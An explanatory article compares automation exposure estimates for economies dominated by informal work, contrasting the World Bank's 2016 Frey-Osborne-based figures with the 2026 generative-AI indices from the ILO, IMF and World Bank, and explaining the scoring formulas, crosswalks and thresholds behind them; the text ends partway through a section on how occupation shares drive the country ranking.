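# Why automation exposure estimates disagree for economies dominated by informal work

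## What do automation exposure estimates measure?

An automation exposure estimate measures how much of the work in an economy a technology could do. Researchers score occupations or tasks against the technology's abilities, then count the people who hold those jobs. International organisations have produced such estimates for well over a hundred countries, including many where most people farm, trade or work for themselves. The published figures for those countries can differ by a factor of ten or more.

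The World Bank has published figures at both ends of that range. *World Development Report 2016* (2016) estimated that it was technically possible to automate two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, gave figures for individual countries in a talk that October, published in Brookings' *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty* (2016). The World Economic Forum's article *Are robots really going to take your job?* (2016), from March of that year, also reported the Bank's figure for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *World Development Report 2026* (2026) put the figure for low- and middle-income countries at 4.5%, for generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

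| Year | Economies | Share of jobs open to automation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Developing countries | two-thirds | World Bank |
| 2016 | Ethiopia | 85% | Brookings |
| 2016 | India | 69% | Brookings |
| 2016 | OECD | 57% | World Economic Forum |
| 2026 | Low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | World Bank |
| 2026 | High-income countries | 14.2% | World Bank |

The ranking of countries reversed, and the size of the estimates changed too. Ethiopia was far above the rich countries in 2016, but in 2026 the rich countries had more than three times the share of the poorer ones. A change in what people do for a living cannot explain this. In India, farming kept between 43% and 45% of the workforce from 2014 to 2023, according to Chaturvedi in *Statsguru*, a data column in the newspaper Business Standard. Both the technology being assessed and the scoring method changed. The Bank based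 its 2016 figures on the probabilities of computerisation that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had given to American occupations. It based its 2026 figure on ratings of how far generative AI could do each occupation's tasks.

### Exposure and displacement

Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do, or greatly speed up, a job's tasks. Displacement is the actual loss of work or earnings because a technology does what a worker did. Public discussion often treats exposure as if it were displacement. In *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty*, Kim described jobs as "threatened" by automation and added the caveat "If this is true". The following spring, Business Insider's *The head of the World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* quoted him as saying, without that caveat, that two-thirds of existing jobs in developing countries "will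 be wiped out by automation". *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018) expresses the same two-thirds as 1.8 billion jobs, but describes them as "susceptible".

The World Bank described 4.5% of jobs as "amenable to automation" in its report, but as "at risk" in its press release of 4 August (World Bank, 2026).

Exposure can lead to automation or augmentation. A job is automated when AI does most of its tasks, and augmented when AI helps a worker who is still needed. The glossary of the 2026 report distinguishes the two by whether people continue to perform and oversee the work. Nobody has observed which will happen to a given job, so the Bank infers it from the exposure score, treating highly exposed jobs as more likely to be automated and jobs with medium exposure as more likely to be augmented.

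The headline figure depends heavily on which categories are counted. Besides its 4.5%, the Bank estimated that AI could complement another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries. Together, the two categories cover about 21% of jobs in the poorer group and 33% in the richer one. Exposure in its full sense includes both, so the estimate for developing countries becomes roughly a third of the 2016 figure, whereas 4.5% is about a fifteenth of it. The 4.5% is still the closer comparison, because the 2016 figure covered only replacement.

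### The shared formula

Most estimates, old and new, come from one sum:

$$E = \sum_{o} s_o \times x_o$$

Here $o$ runs over all occupations, $s_o$ is the share of workers in occupation $o$, and $x_o$ is that occupation's exposure score, usually between 0 and 1. A hypothetical economy with three occupations illustrates the calculation.

| Occupation | Employment share | Exposure score | Product |
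|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Market traders | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Office clerks | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| All workers | 100% | | 0.32 |

The result, 0.32, is a mean score. It doesn't mean that 32% of jobs can be automated, since no occupation in the example scores 0.32 and most workers score well below it. To get a share of jobs, researchers often count the workers who score above a cut-off, which is the same as replacing each score with 1 or 0 before averaging. This gives a threshold share. For the same workers and scores, a cut-off of 0.5 counts only the clerks and gives 10%, while a cut-off of 0.3 also counts the traders and gives 40%.

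A second team, thinking of tractors and harvesters, might give farmers a score of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The mean score would more than double, to 0.68, and the share of workers above 0.5 would rise from 10% to 70%. In a country where farmers make up 2% of the workforce, the same change would move the mean by only about 0.01. An estimate for a farming country therefore depends largely on how researchers score farming.

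Some researchers score individual workers instead of whole occupations, using the tasks those workers report doing. They then add up the workers' scores in the same way as occupation scores.

### Where the shares and scores come from

An occupation is a class of jobs with similar duties, such as primary school teacher. A task is one piece of the work, such as marking exercises. Employment shares come from censuses and labour force surveys. Interviewers record what people do, and statisticians give each answer an occupation code. Calculating exposure scores also requires a more detailed description of what each occupation involves, and few poorer countries have one of their own.

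Researchers mostly use two international sources, which Gayani Hurulle and Rojie Ekanayake of the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia compare in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (2026). O*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor, describes about 900 occupations through some 19,000 task statements, and also covers skills, abilities and working conditions. ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, has 436 detailed categories and 3,123 tasks. Its codes run from one digit for broad groups to four digits for detailed ones. ISCO-08 is much less detailed than O*NET, but its categories match those of most national statistical offices.

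Exposure scores often use American occupation codes, while the data on workers use international or national ones. Researchers join the two with a crosswalk, a table that converts the codes of one classification into those of another. The conversion loses detail. For example, O*NET has a separate entry for orthopaedic surgeons, with its own list of tasks, but ISCO-08 groups them with all other specialist physicians under code 2212, specialist medical practitioners. Whoever builds the crosswalk has to decide how to merge the American scores for all those specialists into one.

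Even a perfect crosswalk would rely on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same things everywhere. Hurulle and Ekanayake doubt that a paediatrician in a poor Asian country, with more patients and less equipment, does the same mix of tasks as one in the United States. They find the assumption easier to defend for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on soil, climate, local production systems and available tools. Given the arithmetic above, this is a problem because the occupation with the least trustworthy borrowed score often has the largest weight in the estimate.

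### Informal workers and the self-employed

Four terms describe most of the workers whom these estimates have trouble with.

Informal employment is work for pay or profit that is not covered, in law or in practice, by formal arrangements such as labour law, social security, income tax and business registration. WIEGO, a research and advocacy network concerned with informal workers, sets out this definition, which labour statisticians adopted internationally in 2023. Under this definition, a worker has an informal job if the law protects them but their employer ignores it.

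An own-account worker is self-employed and has no regular employees, like a woman who sells vegetables from her own stall. A contributing family worker works unpaid in a relative's business or farm and isn't responsible for the main decisions. Statisticians call these two groups together "vulnerable employment", the measure in Our World in Data's *Share of workers in vulnerable employment* (2026).

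Statistical standards differ on whether subsistence farmers, who farm mainly to feed their households, count as employed. The current standard, as WIEGO explains, treats growing food for one's own use as a separate form of work outside employment. Many published series, including the one in Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), still follow an older standard that counts it as employment. When a country switches standards, a large number of farmers can drop out of $s_o$ even if they all keep farming.

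Informal employment made up 57.9% of employment worldwide in 2025 and has barely changed since 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. In sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries, the share was close to nine in ten. The share falls steeply as countries' income rises. *Trends in the World of Work* (2025), from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, gives International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates of 89% in low-income countries, 82% in lower-middle-income, 50% in upper-middle-income and 16% in high-income countries.

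Chaturvedi puts the informal share of employment in India at 88.4% in 2024, with rates of 98.7% in agriculture, 85.1% in services and 77.3% in industry. This agrees with the ILO finding that Pathak (2025) reports in *Informal Employment In India Remains Close To 90 Per Cent Since 2014*. Rwanda's share was 90.4% in 2024, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Annual Report*. In neighbouring Uganda, the share was 89.2% in the 2025 survey, Kyomugisha reports in *Uganda's labour market dominated by informal sector as unemployment holds at 12.2%*.

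Differences of a point or two between countries mean little. Data For India's *Measuring the informal sector and informal employment* notes that international norms define an informal job but let each country decide how to combine the criteria. India's labour survey, for example, asks employees about contracts, social security and paid leave, and reports the three answers separately.

Informal work and self-employment overlap heavily in poor countries, but they are different categories. Most informal workers are own-account or contributing family workers, according to UN DESA. Self-employment concerns whom a person works for, while informality concerns whether rules and protections reach the job. A pharmacist who owns a registered shop and pays her taxes is therefore self-employed and formal, while a packer whom a registered factory employs off the books is an employee and informal. Like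 the packer, 28% of informal workers in high-income countries work in formal enterprises. In Timor-Leste and Cambodia, more than half of public-sector jobs are also informal, according to an ILO analysis summarised in People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*.

The formula has no term for informality or self-employment. Two bookkeepers with the same occupation code get the same score, even if one has a contract with a bank and the other keeps accounts for stallholders in a notebook. Informality and self-employment affect the result only through the occupations in which such workers cluster. This clustering is strong in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The World Bank reports that more than half of workers there work for themselves, and that most of the very small businesses that employ nearly everyone are in farming, retail and hospitality.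 The scores for farmers, shopkeepers and food sellers therefore largely determine the estimate for these countries, and the task descriptions behind those scores often come from an American database.

### No date, no adoption rate, no wage

An exposure score measures whether a technology could do a task. It usually doesn't measure when that might happen, how many employers or traders would adopt the technology, or whether it would cost less than the person who does the work now. A harvesting machine gets the same score in Iowa and in Ethiopia, though Ethiopian farm labourers earn a small fraction of what American farm labourers earn.

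In 2016, the World Bank specified in the caption to its chart that two-thirds of jobs were susceptible to automation "from a technological standpoint" and named low wages and slow adoption as moderating forces. In a sample of developing countries, only about one-third of urban jobs involved any digital technology. The chart also included a second set of figures, adjusted for delays in adoption. Brookings (2017) reproduced both sets and noted that the delays make most of the susceptible jobs safer in the short term. The percentages that Kim quoted and newspapers repeated were unadjusted.

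The lack of a date can also make an estimate too low. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite work by Dominski and Lee, who asked language models what percentage of each occupation's tasks generative AI could perform at successive stages of its development. For customer service representatives, the estimate rose from about 50% with the systems of late 2022 to about 80% with those available two years later, although the job had not changed. An index built on the earlier systems measures exposure only to those systems, but people still use it after better ones have replaced them.

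## Why did occupation-based estimates put the poorest countries most at risk?

The World Bank's 2016 figures for Ethiopia and India were based on an estimate for the United States. Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013; journal version 2017), gave each of 702 American occupations a probability of computerisation, meaning automation with computer-controlled equipment, including robots. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. The World Bank applied the American probabilities to workforces around the world. Low-paid manual and clerical jobs had the highest probabilities, so the countries where most people do such work came out as the most exposed.

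### How Frey and Osborne scored American jobs

Frey and Osborne drew on the engineering literature and a workshop at Oxford University to identify three obstacles to automation, which they called engineering bottlenecks. Robots had trouble recognising objects in clutter and handling irregular ones. Computers lacked creative intelligence and the social intelligence that people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Frey and Osborne argued that it was already technically possible to automate almost any task outside these areas, given enough data.

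To measure the obstacles, they picked nine ratings from the 2010 version of O*NET, the American occupational database.

| Obstacle | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

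Most of these ratings record the level of ability an occupation requires. O*NET's examples for manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges into crates at speed (medium), and performing open-heart surgery (high).

Next, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the task lists of 70 occupations and labeled each occupation 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. The appendix lists 37 occupations labeled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and sewing machine operators, and 33 labeled 0, including surgeons, clergy and plumbers.

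A statistical model, known as a Gaussian process classifier, extended these 70 judgements to all 702 occupations. The model assigns each occupation a hidden automatability value $f$, which depends on its nine ratings, and converts that value into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an $f$ of 2 gives about 0.88, and an $f$ of −3 gives about 0.05. The model assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of $f$, so an unlabelled occupation's probability depends mainly on the labelled occupations it most resembles. An occupation that resembles none of them ends up near 0.5. The model can also give a labelled occupation a probability that contradicts its label, if that label doesn't fit the general pattern. For example, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a probability of 0.94.

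Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and using it to predict the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels and can't show whether those labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this, treating the labels as noisy measurements and noting that nobody can judge whether an occupation is computerisable until it has been computerised.

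Finally, they added up the American workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which gave the 47%. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in those below 0.3. Because of the 0.7 cutoff, the 47% includes all carpenters, at 0.72, but no maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69.

### Why manual work scored high

Frey and Osborne had machine learning and mobile robots in mind. They wrote about Google's driverless cars, a Spanish food company's lettuce-sorting robots, and Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a worker could train by guiding its arms. They expected agricultural vehicles and forklifts to be automated soon. They also expected software to take over some work with language, such as legal writing, and gave technical writers a 0.89 probability of automation. Human-like conversation and creative work seemed much further off. Chat programs were still failing to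 convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human. Writers and authors had a probability of only 0.038.

Economists had expected computers to replace mainly routine tasks, which follow set rules, and to leave hands-on work in changing surroundings largely alone. Frey and Osborne argued that pattern recognition had made a lot of non-routine work, such as driving, automatable too. Their appendix therefore gives both kinds of job high probabilities of automation, with data entry keyers at 0.99 and taxi drivers at 0.89.

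| Average rating | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

High-risk occupations require less originality and social perceptiveness than low-risk ones but more manual dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation. This is probably because many of the jobs that the researchers labeled as safe were professional ones that need little manual skill. Cramped work space seems to have protected some jobs, and it is most common in the medium-risk group, which includes most installation and repair work.

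These ratings are a poor guide to small-scale farming. Frey and Osborne knew that robots struggle in unstructured surroundings, and gave homes and building sites as examples. But their only direct measure of such surroundings was the rating for cramped work space, which misses unstructured places that aren't cramped, such as a steep field with several crops growing together.

Other jobs common in informal economies also had high probabilities of computerisation: 0.94 for street vendors, 0.92 for retail salespeople, 0.88 for construction labourers and 0.84 for tailors and dressmakers. Within the United States, the probability rose as wages and education fell. Applying the same scores abroad would put almost any country with a large low-paid workforce near the top of the risk ranking, regardless of whether its employers could afford to automate.

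### From American jobs to the developing world

For its 2016 report, the World Bank weighted Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities by employment in each occupation, using about ten collections of surveys and labour statistics. The results covered 41 economies and the OECD. On technical feasibility alone, the estimated share of jobs at risk was 85% in Ethiopia, 77% in China and 69% in India. Kim also quoted the figure for China in his Brookings talk, according to Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift*.

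The Bank called these figures shares of employment, but strictly they are average probabilities weighted by employment, so they aren't directly comparable with the American 47%.

The evidence on the poorest countries was thin. The chart includes only three countries that the Bank then classed as low-income (Ethiopia, Nepal and Cambodia), and they have the three highest figures. When Brookings reused the data for a publication on Africa, it had figures for only six African countries, including the small and relatively rich islands of Mauritius and Seychelles.

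The Bank argued that the poorest countries ranked highest because many of the jobs that machines can do had already disappeared from advanced economies. Farming is the clearest case. The United States had 12 million farmworkers in 1910 and only 700,000 a century later, though its population had more than tripled. On this view, Ethiopia's figure is high because Ethiopians still do work that machines took over elsewhere long ago.

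This explanation doesn't fit the whole chart. Uzbekistan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan had lower estimates than Uruguay and Croatia, despite being much poorer. Some of the Central Asian data came from a separate set of surveys, so differences in how statisticians coded people's jobs may partly explain this.

The estimates depend on how jobs are coded because Frey and Osborne's probabilities belong to American occupation codes, which few other countries use. The Bank needed a crosswalk to attach them to workers elsewhere. Its note on the chart doesn't name one and refers readers to a background paper. As an illustration, a table in IHE's *Occupational Data for Health (ODH)*, a standard for recording patients' jobs in medical records, matches stall and market sellers to American street vendors, who have a probability of 0.94, and shopkeepers to general and operations managers, who have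 0.16. With this table, a trader who moved from a stall into a shop would go from high risk to low risk, even if she sold the same goods to the same customers.

Sometimes several American occupations correspond to one international category. IHE matches hairdressers to American barbers (0.80), hairdressers and cosmetologists (0.11), and supervisors of personal service workers (0.076). Their simple average is 0.33. Weighting them by employment would give a different figure, and either choice would affect every country with hairdressers in its survey.

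### Farm owners and farm labourers

For a farming country, the match that matters most is the one for farmers. Frey and Osborne's appendix has several candidates.

| American occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 0.047 |
| Supervisors of farming, fishing and forestry workers | 0.57 |
| Miscellaneous agricultural workers, including crop labourers | 0.87 |

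The researchers hand-labelled none of these. They labelled only one occupation in the American group for farming, fishing and forestry workers, hunters and trappers, which they marked as not automatable. The classifier calculated the other probabilities from occupations with similar ratings, most of which have nothing to do with farming.

The American classification treats farm owners as managers, who generally score low for automation risk because their work involves negotiation and original thinking. Farm labourers plant, pick and carry for somebody else. A subsistence farmer in Ethiopia does both jobs. She decides what to plant and when to sell a goat, but she also does the weeding, so neither occupation's automation probability describes her work well.

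IHE matches subsistence crop farmers to American crop labourers, which would give them a score of 0.87. *ISCO SOC Crosswalk process* (2012), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' account of how it linked US occupation codes to ISCO-08, describes labourers as a poor match because ISCO-08 places subsistence farmers above its lowest skill level. Bureau staff generally treated subsistence farmers like farmers who grow for the market, and noted that subsistence "does not necessarily mean low skills".

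Following that advice wouldn't necessarily produce a low score. IHE matches market crop growers to farm supervisors, who score 0.57, and to equipment operators, whose group scores 0.87. It matches American farm owners to agricultural production managers, a category that would include few smallholders, so the farm owners' score of 0.047 would rarely be assigned to small farmers.

Ethiopia's 85% suggests that the Bank also gave Ethiopian farmers a high score. Most Ethiopians work in farming, so the national figure could not have come close to 85% if farmers had scored 0.05. A workforce made up entirely of American farm labourers would score 87%. Where half of all workers farm, coding them as farm labourers rather than farmers raises the total by about 40 percentage points.

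A high exposure score could be right for an Ethiopian farmer who ploughs with oxen, because tractors can do some of her work. But the classifier's score is based on how closely American farm labourers resemble other American workers. O*NET's ratings of those labourers cover only the work that was left after tractors took over the ploughing generations ago.

### The adjustment for slow adoption

The World Bank didn't expect the exposed jobs to disappear soon. It wrote that large-scale net job destruction should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term. But it saw scope for faster automation where wages were rising and in countries with large manufacturing or offshored industries.

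The Bank adjusted for slow adoption by reducing the raw probabilities according to how late earlier technologies had reached each country, as estimated by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. The longer the delay, the larger the reduction, so the adjustment lowers the figures most for poor countries such as Ethiopia and least for OECD countries. The Bank showed the adjusted values for individual countries only in the chart, and discussed the two-thirds figure in the text. That may have helped the unadjusted figures spread more widely.

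The adjustment assumes that new technologies will spread with delays similar to those of earlier ones. It has no separate term for wages, so low wages affect the adjusted figures only to the extent that they slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

The Bank then built an index of expected labour market disruption, which gave equal weight to the adjusted probability for the average job and to how intensively people used digital technology at work. To look ahead, it assigned each country the technology use of countries at the next level of development. It concluded that more advanced economies could expect larger disruptions in the near future, because they used more technology and their higher wages made automation more profitable. The 2016 report thus ranked poor countries highest for technical feasibility but rich countries highest for near-term disruption.

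The Bank expected slower automation in developing countries partly because more jobs there depend on manual dexterity. But in Frey and Osborne's results, from which the Bank borrowed its scores, high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, so a country with many such jobs would tend to get a higher risk estimate.

### What Frey and Osborne did not claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They considered only whether technology could replace workers in the jobs that existed in 2010, over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two". They left out new jobs, and changes within an occupation when a machine takes over some tasks and frees people for others. They also did not predict regulation, public resistance, or how many years engineers would need to overcome the remaining obstacles.

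Frey and Osborne's caveat about wages matters most for poor countries. Employers may adopt labour-saving machines only where labour is scarce or expensive compared with capital. Their example was eighteenth-century cotton production, which mechanised first in Britain because wages there were high relative to the price of machines. Silicon Republic's *Developing countries left behind by automation, research suggests* used the same example to explain why jobs that had vanished from Britain survived in Ethiopia. For the United States, Frey and Osborne could argue that wages would rise relative to capital prices in the long run and make computerisation increasingly profitable. That argument is much less useful for forecasting automation in Ethiopia, where wages start much lower.

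The main criticism of Frey and Osborne's method is that it treats everyone in an occupation alike. One bookkeeper may spend most of the day entering figures, and another may spend it advising clients, but both get a probability of 0.98. They had a partial defence, since they labelled an occupation 1 only if they thought machines could do every task in it. But they applied this test only to the 70 occupations they labelled. The classifier scored the other 632 from nine average ratings, without any information about their individual tasks.

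Economists working with the OECD produced much lower estimates by using workers' own reports of their tasks. The Pathways Commission's *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019) lists two of these studies, covering 21 and 32 OECD countries, alongside Frey and Osborne's work and the World Bank's. Most developing countries were in neither study, so there were fewer alternatives to the Bank's figures in the places where the American job descriptions were least likely to fit.

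Other writers also dropped some of the qualifications when they repeated the figures. The Bank wrote that two-thirds of jobs could be susceptible "in coming decades". Two years later, *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* described the same two-thirds as susceptible "from today's technological standpoint". In 2026, Devex's article was still online with the unadjusted percentages for Ethiopia, China and India.

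## Why do language-model exposure indices find the poorest countries least exposed?

In 2016 the World Bank estimated that 85% of Ethiopian jobs could be automated. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study by ILO and World Bank researchers, estimated that no more than 10% were exposed to generative AI, compared with 30% or more in the United States and France.

A language-model exposure index scores each occupation on how far generative AI could do its tasks. Such indices became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jobs that involve writing, calculating and advising get high scores, while jobs that involve digging, carrying and building get low ones, so countries where most people do physical work come out as the least exposed.

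### How researchers score an occupation

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) adapts a widely used index that predates ChatGPT to language models. The index links ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, reading comprehension, language modelling and video games, to 52 human abilities. The abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, come from O*NET, which rates American occupations on each one.

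To connect the two lists, the researchers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, according to del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of exposure measures. People there rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The researchers then calculated an exposure score for each ability $j$ and a weighted average for each occupation $k$:

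$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{Score}_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rating that connects application $i$ with ability $j$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that application. $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are O*NET's ratings of how prevalent and important ability $j$ is in occupation $k$.

Suppose there were only two abilities: oral comprehension, with an exposure of 0.8, and arm-hand steadiness, with 0.1. A receptionist's job with combined weights of 20 for oral comprehension and 5 for arm-hand steadiness would score 0.66. A farm labourer's job with the weights reversed would score 0.24.

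None of the ten applications in this index moves a physical object, so a better harvesting machine would leave every score unchanged. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had driverless vehicles and robot arms in mind when they labelled occupations.

Felten and his co-authors originally gave all ten applications a weight of 1. For the language-model version, they kept that weight for language modelling and set the other nine to 0. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original ranking, while telemarketers and university teachers of literature, languages and history led the new one. Across all occupations, though, the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.979, probably because most of the applications relate to the same mental abilities.

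The scores rank occupations but have no natural cut-off above which a job counts as exposed. They also don't show what effect exposure would have. Felten and colleagues point out that a language model could give a telemarketer useful prompts during a call, or make the call itself.

Eloundou and colleagues used a more concrete test in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). For each task in O*NET, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They separated tasks where the model alone would be enough from tasks that would also need extra software, such as a program that lets the model search a company's files. A common version of the score gives half weight to tasks that need the extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could at least halve the time for three of them alone and another four with added software, the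 occupation's score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, both applied this test. Their scores have a correlation of 0.90 across occupations, according to the World Bank's 2026 report. This agreement is reassuring, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that a model's ratings of its own abilities may be wrong, and that its answers may reflect what people commonly write about AI and jobs more than how the work is done. The problem is likely to be worse for work that people seldom write about, such as subsistence farming.

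The ILO built its index on the international classification of occupations, ISCO-08, instead of American job descriptions. For the first version, in 2023, its researchers had ChatGPT score every task in ISCO-08 and justify each score. For the second, in *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) worked with Poland's National Research Institute, NASK, and used Poland's occupational classification, which lists 29,753 tasks and maps directly onto ISCO-08.

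In a survey, 1,640 workers rated how far generative AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of the Polish tasks, giving 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task. Experts reviewed the results, and a generative AI model then predicted scores for the tasks the workers had not rated. The workers rated fewer than one in ten of the tasks, so most of the scores are a model's extrapolation from human opinions.

ISCO-08 has no ratings of how important each task is, so the ILO's researchers weighted all tasks in an occupation equally. This could distort the scores of small traders. If a shopkeeper's job description lists serving customers and keeping accounts, the two tasks count the same, even if she spends most of the day serving customers and ten minutes on her accounts.

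### Sorting exposed jobs into automation and augmentation

An average score can't show whether AI would replace a worker or help one. Two occupations with ten tasks each could both average 0.5. In one, every task scores 0.5. In the other, five tasks score 0.9 and five score 0.1, so a worker could hand half the tasks to AI but would still have to do the rest. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0 for the first occupation and 0.4 for the second.

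The ILO–NASK index uses both the average and the standard deviation to place each occupation in one of six categories.

| Category | Average task score | Variation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Very low | Low |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Some tasks have moderate potential |
| Gradient 1 | Low | High |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | Mixed |
| Gradient 3 | High | Lower, with growing automation risk |
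| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low |

An occupation counts as exposed if it falls in any of the four gradients. Gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation, and gradients 3 and 4 towards automation. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research by Hampole and others that gives some support for using the spread in this way. In that research, demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased with the spread in exposure between tasks.

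Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) separated the two outcomes differently. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) added an index of complementarity, developed by Pizzinelli and others, to Felten's definition of exposure. Complementarity is the potential for AI to support a worker who remains necessary. The index is based on a job's social, ethical and physical circumstances and the skill it requires. A job has high complementarity if mistakes would be serious and people would be unlikely to let a machine work unsupervised, as in flying an aeroplane.

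The adjustment matters for occupations such as judges, who are among the twenty most exposed in both versions of Felten's index because their work consists of reading, reasoning and writing. A court that lets software summarise case files may still insist that a person decide the verdict. Telemarketers have much less protection, since a bad sales call does little harm.

The complementarity index divides exposed jobs into two groups without changing how many jobs count as exposed. Cazzaniga and his co-authors counted about 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed. They estimated that AI could harm about half of these, or roughly 30% of all jobs, while the other half could benefit from higher productivity.

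Felten's scores have no natural cut-off, so the IMF counts a job as exposed if its occupation scores above the median occupation. The 60% therefore means that 60% of workers in advanced economies are in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks, the ranking of occupations would stay the same, and so would the percentage. The figure is useful for comparing countries, but it's a poor measure of how much work AI can do.

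### Exposure by country income group

All of these methods give the same order of countries.

| Estimate | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | 26% | 40% (emerging economies) | 60% (advanced economies) |
| ILO, 2025 | 11% | 20% (lower-middle), 25% (upper-middle) | 34% |
| ILO and World Bank, 2026 | about 15% | | about 32% |

In each row, the richest group is between two and three times as exposed as the poorest. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, a blog post about an analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, also reports lower exposure in low-income than in high-income countries. The estimates differ more in level than in how they rank the income groups, largely because the IMF's median cut-off counts about half of all occupations as exposed, while the ILO's gradients count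 only about a quarter.

These percentages include jobs that AI might improve. In its press release for the 2025 index, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO stressed that it was reporting potential exposure and expected most exposed jobs to change, not disappear. The estimates are much lower for jobs at high risk of automation. Researchers using the ILO's 2023 index put only 0.4% of jobs in low-income countries in the category most open to automation, compared with 5.5% in high-income countries.

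### How the World Bank arrived at 4.5%

The World Bank adapted its 2026 figures from the joint study with the ILO. The researchers began with 50 countries whose surveys record workers' occupations using detailed four-digit ISCO-08 codes. They matched each worker's code to its ILO–NASK category and added up the workers in each category.

Many other countries publish employment only for broad occupational groups. A group such as clerks can include occupations with quite different scores, so the researchers needed an average for each group. They took it from a similar country with detailed data, which they chose by comparing occupational structure, internet use, region, income per person and population. The estimate for a country with only broad data therefore assumes that jobs within each group are distributed as they are in that similar country.

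This brought the sample to 135 countries, which have 67% of the world's employment. The Bank's chart covers 137 countries. Its high-exposure jobs correspond to gradients 3 and 4 in the joint study, and its medium-exposure jobs to gradients 1 and 2.

| Outcome | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 4.5% | 14.2% | 9.7 points |
| Augmentation | 16.2% | 18.7% | 2.5 points |
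| All exposed jobs | 20.7% | 32.9% | 12.2 points |

The 18.7% figure comes from *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026), a Himal Press news report on the Bank's findings. Automation accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between rich and poor countries. Measured by augmentation alone, the two groups would look almost alike.

The 4.5% covers a wide range of countries. In a smaller sample of 49 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that less than 3% of employment in low-income countries was at risk of automation, well below the 4.5%. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10% of women's jobs and 6% of men's were at risk. The note to the Bank's chart describes averages across countries and mentions no weights, so the 4.5% may be a simple average, which a small island state would affect as much as India does.

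The automation figure also depends on including gradient 3. In 2025 the ILO reported that jobs at the highest risk of automation made up 9.6% of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5% of men's. The 2026 study combines gradients 3 and 4 and gives about 17% for women and 11% for men. The samples of countries differ, but the wider definition probably explains most of the increase.

The Bank notes that its augmentation figures may be too low, because the index covers only the tasks people already do. An AI tool might let a shopkeeper do something new, such as advertise in a foreign language, but the index would not count it.

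### Why clerks and professionals determine the ranking

These studies use the same score for an occupation in every country. For a high-income country $H$ and a low-income country $L$, the difference in exposure is

$$E_H - E_L = \sum_o (s_{o,H} - s_{o,L}) \times x_o$$

where $s_o$ is again the share of workers in occupation $o$ and $x_o$ is its score. The score has no country label, so the whole difference comes from how many people hold each job. For a threshold share, $x_o$ is simply 1 or 0.

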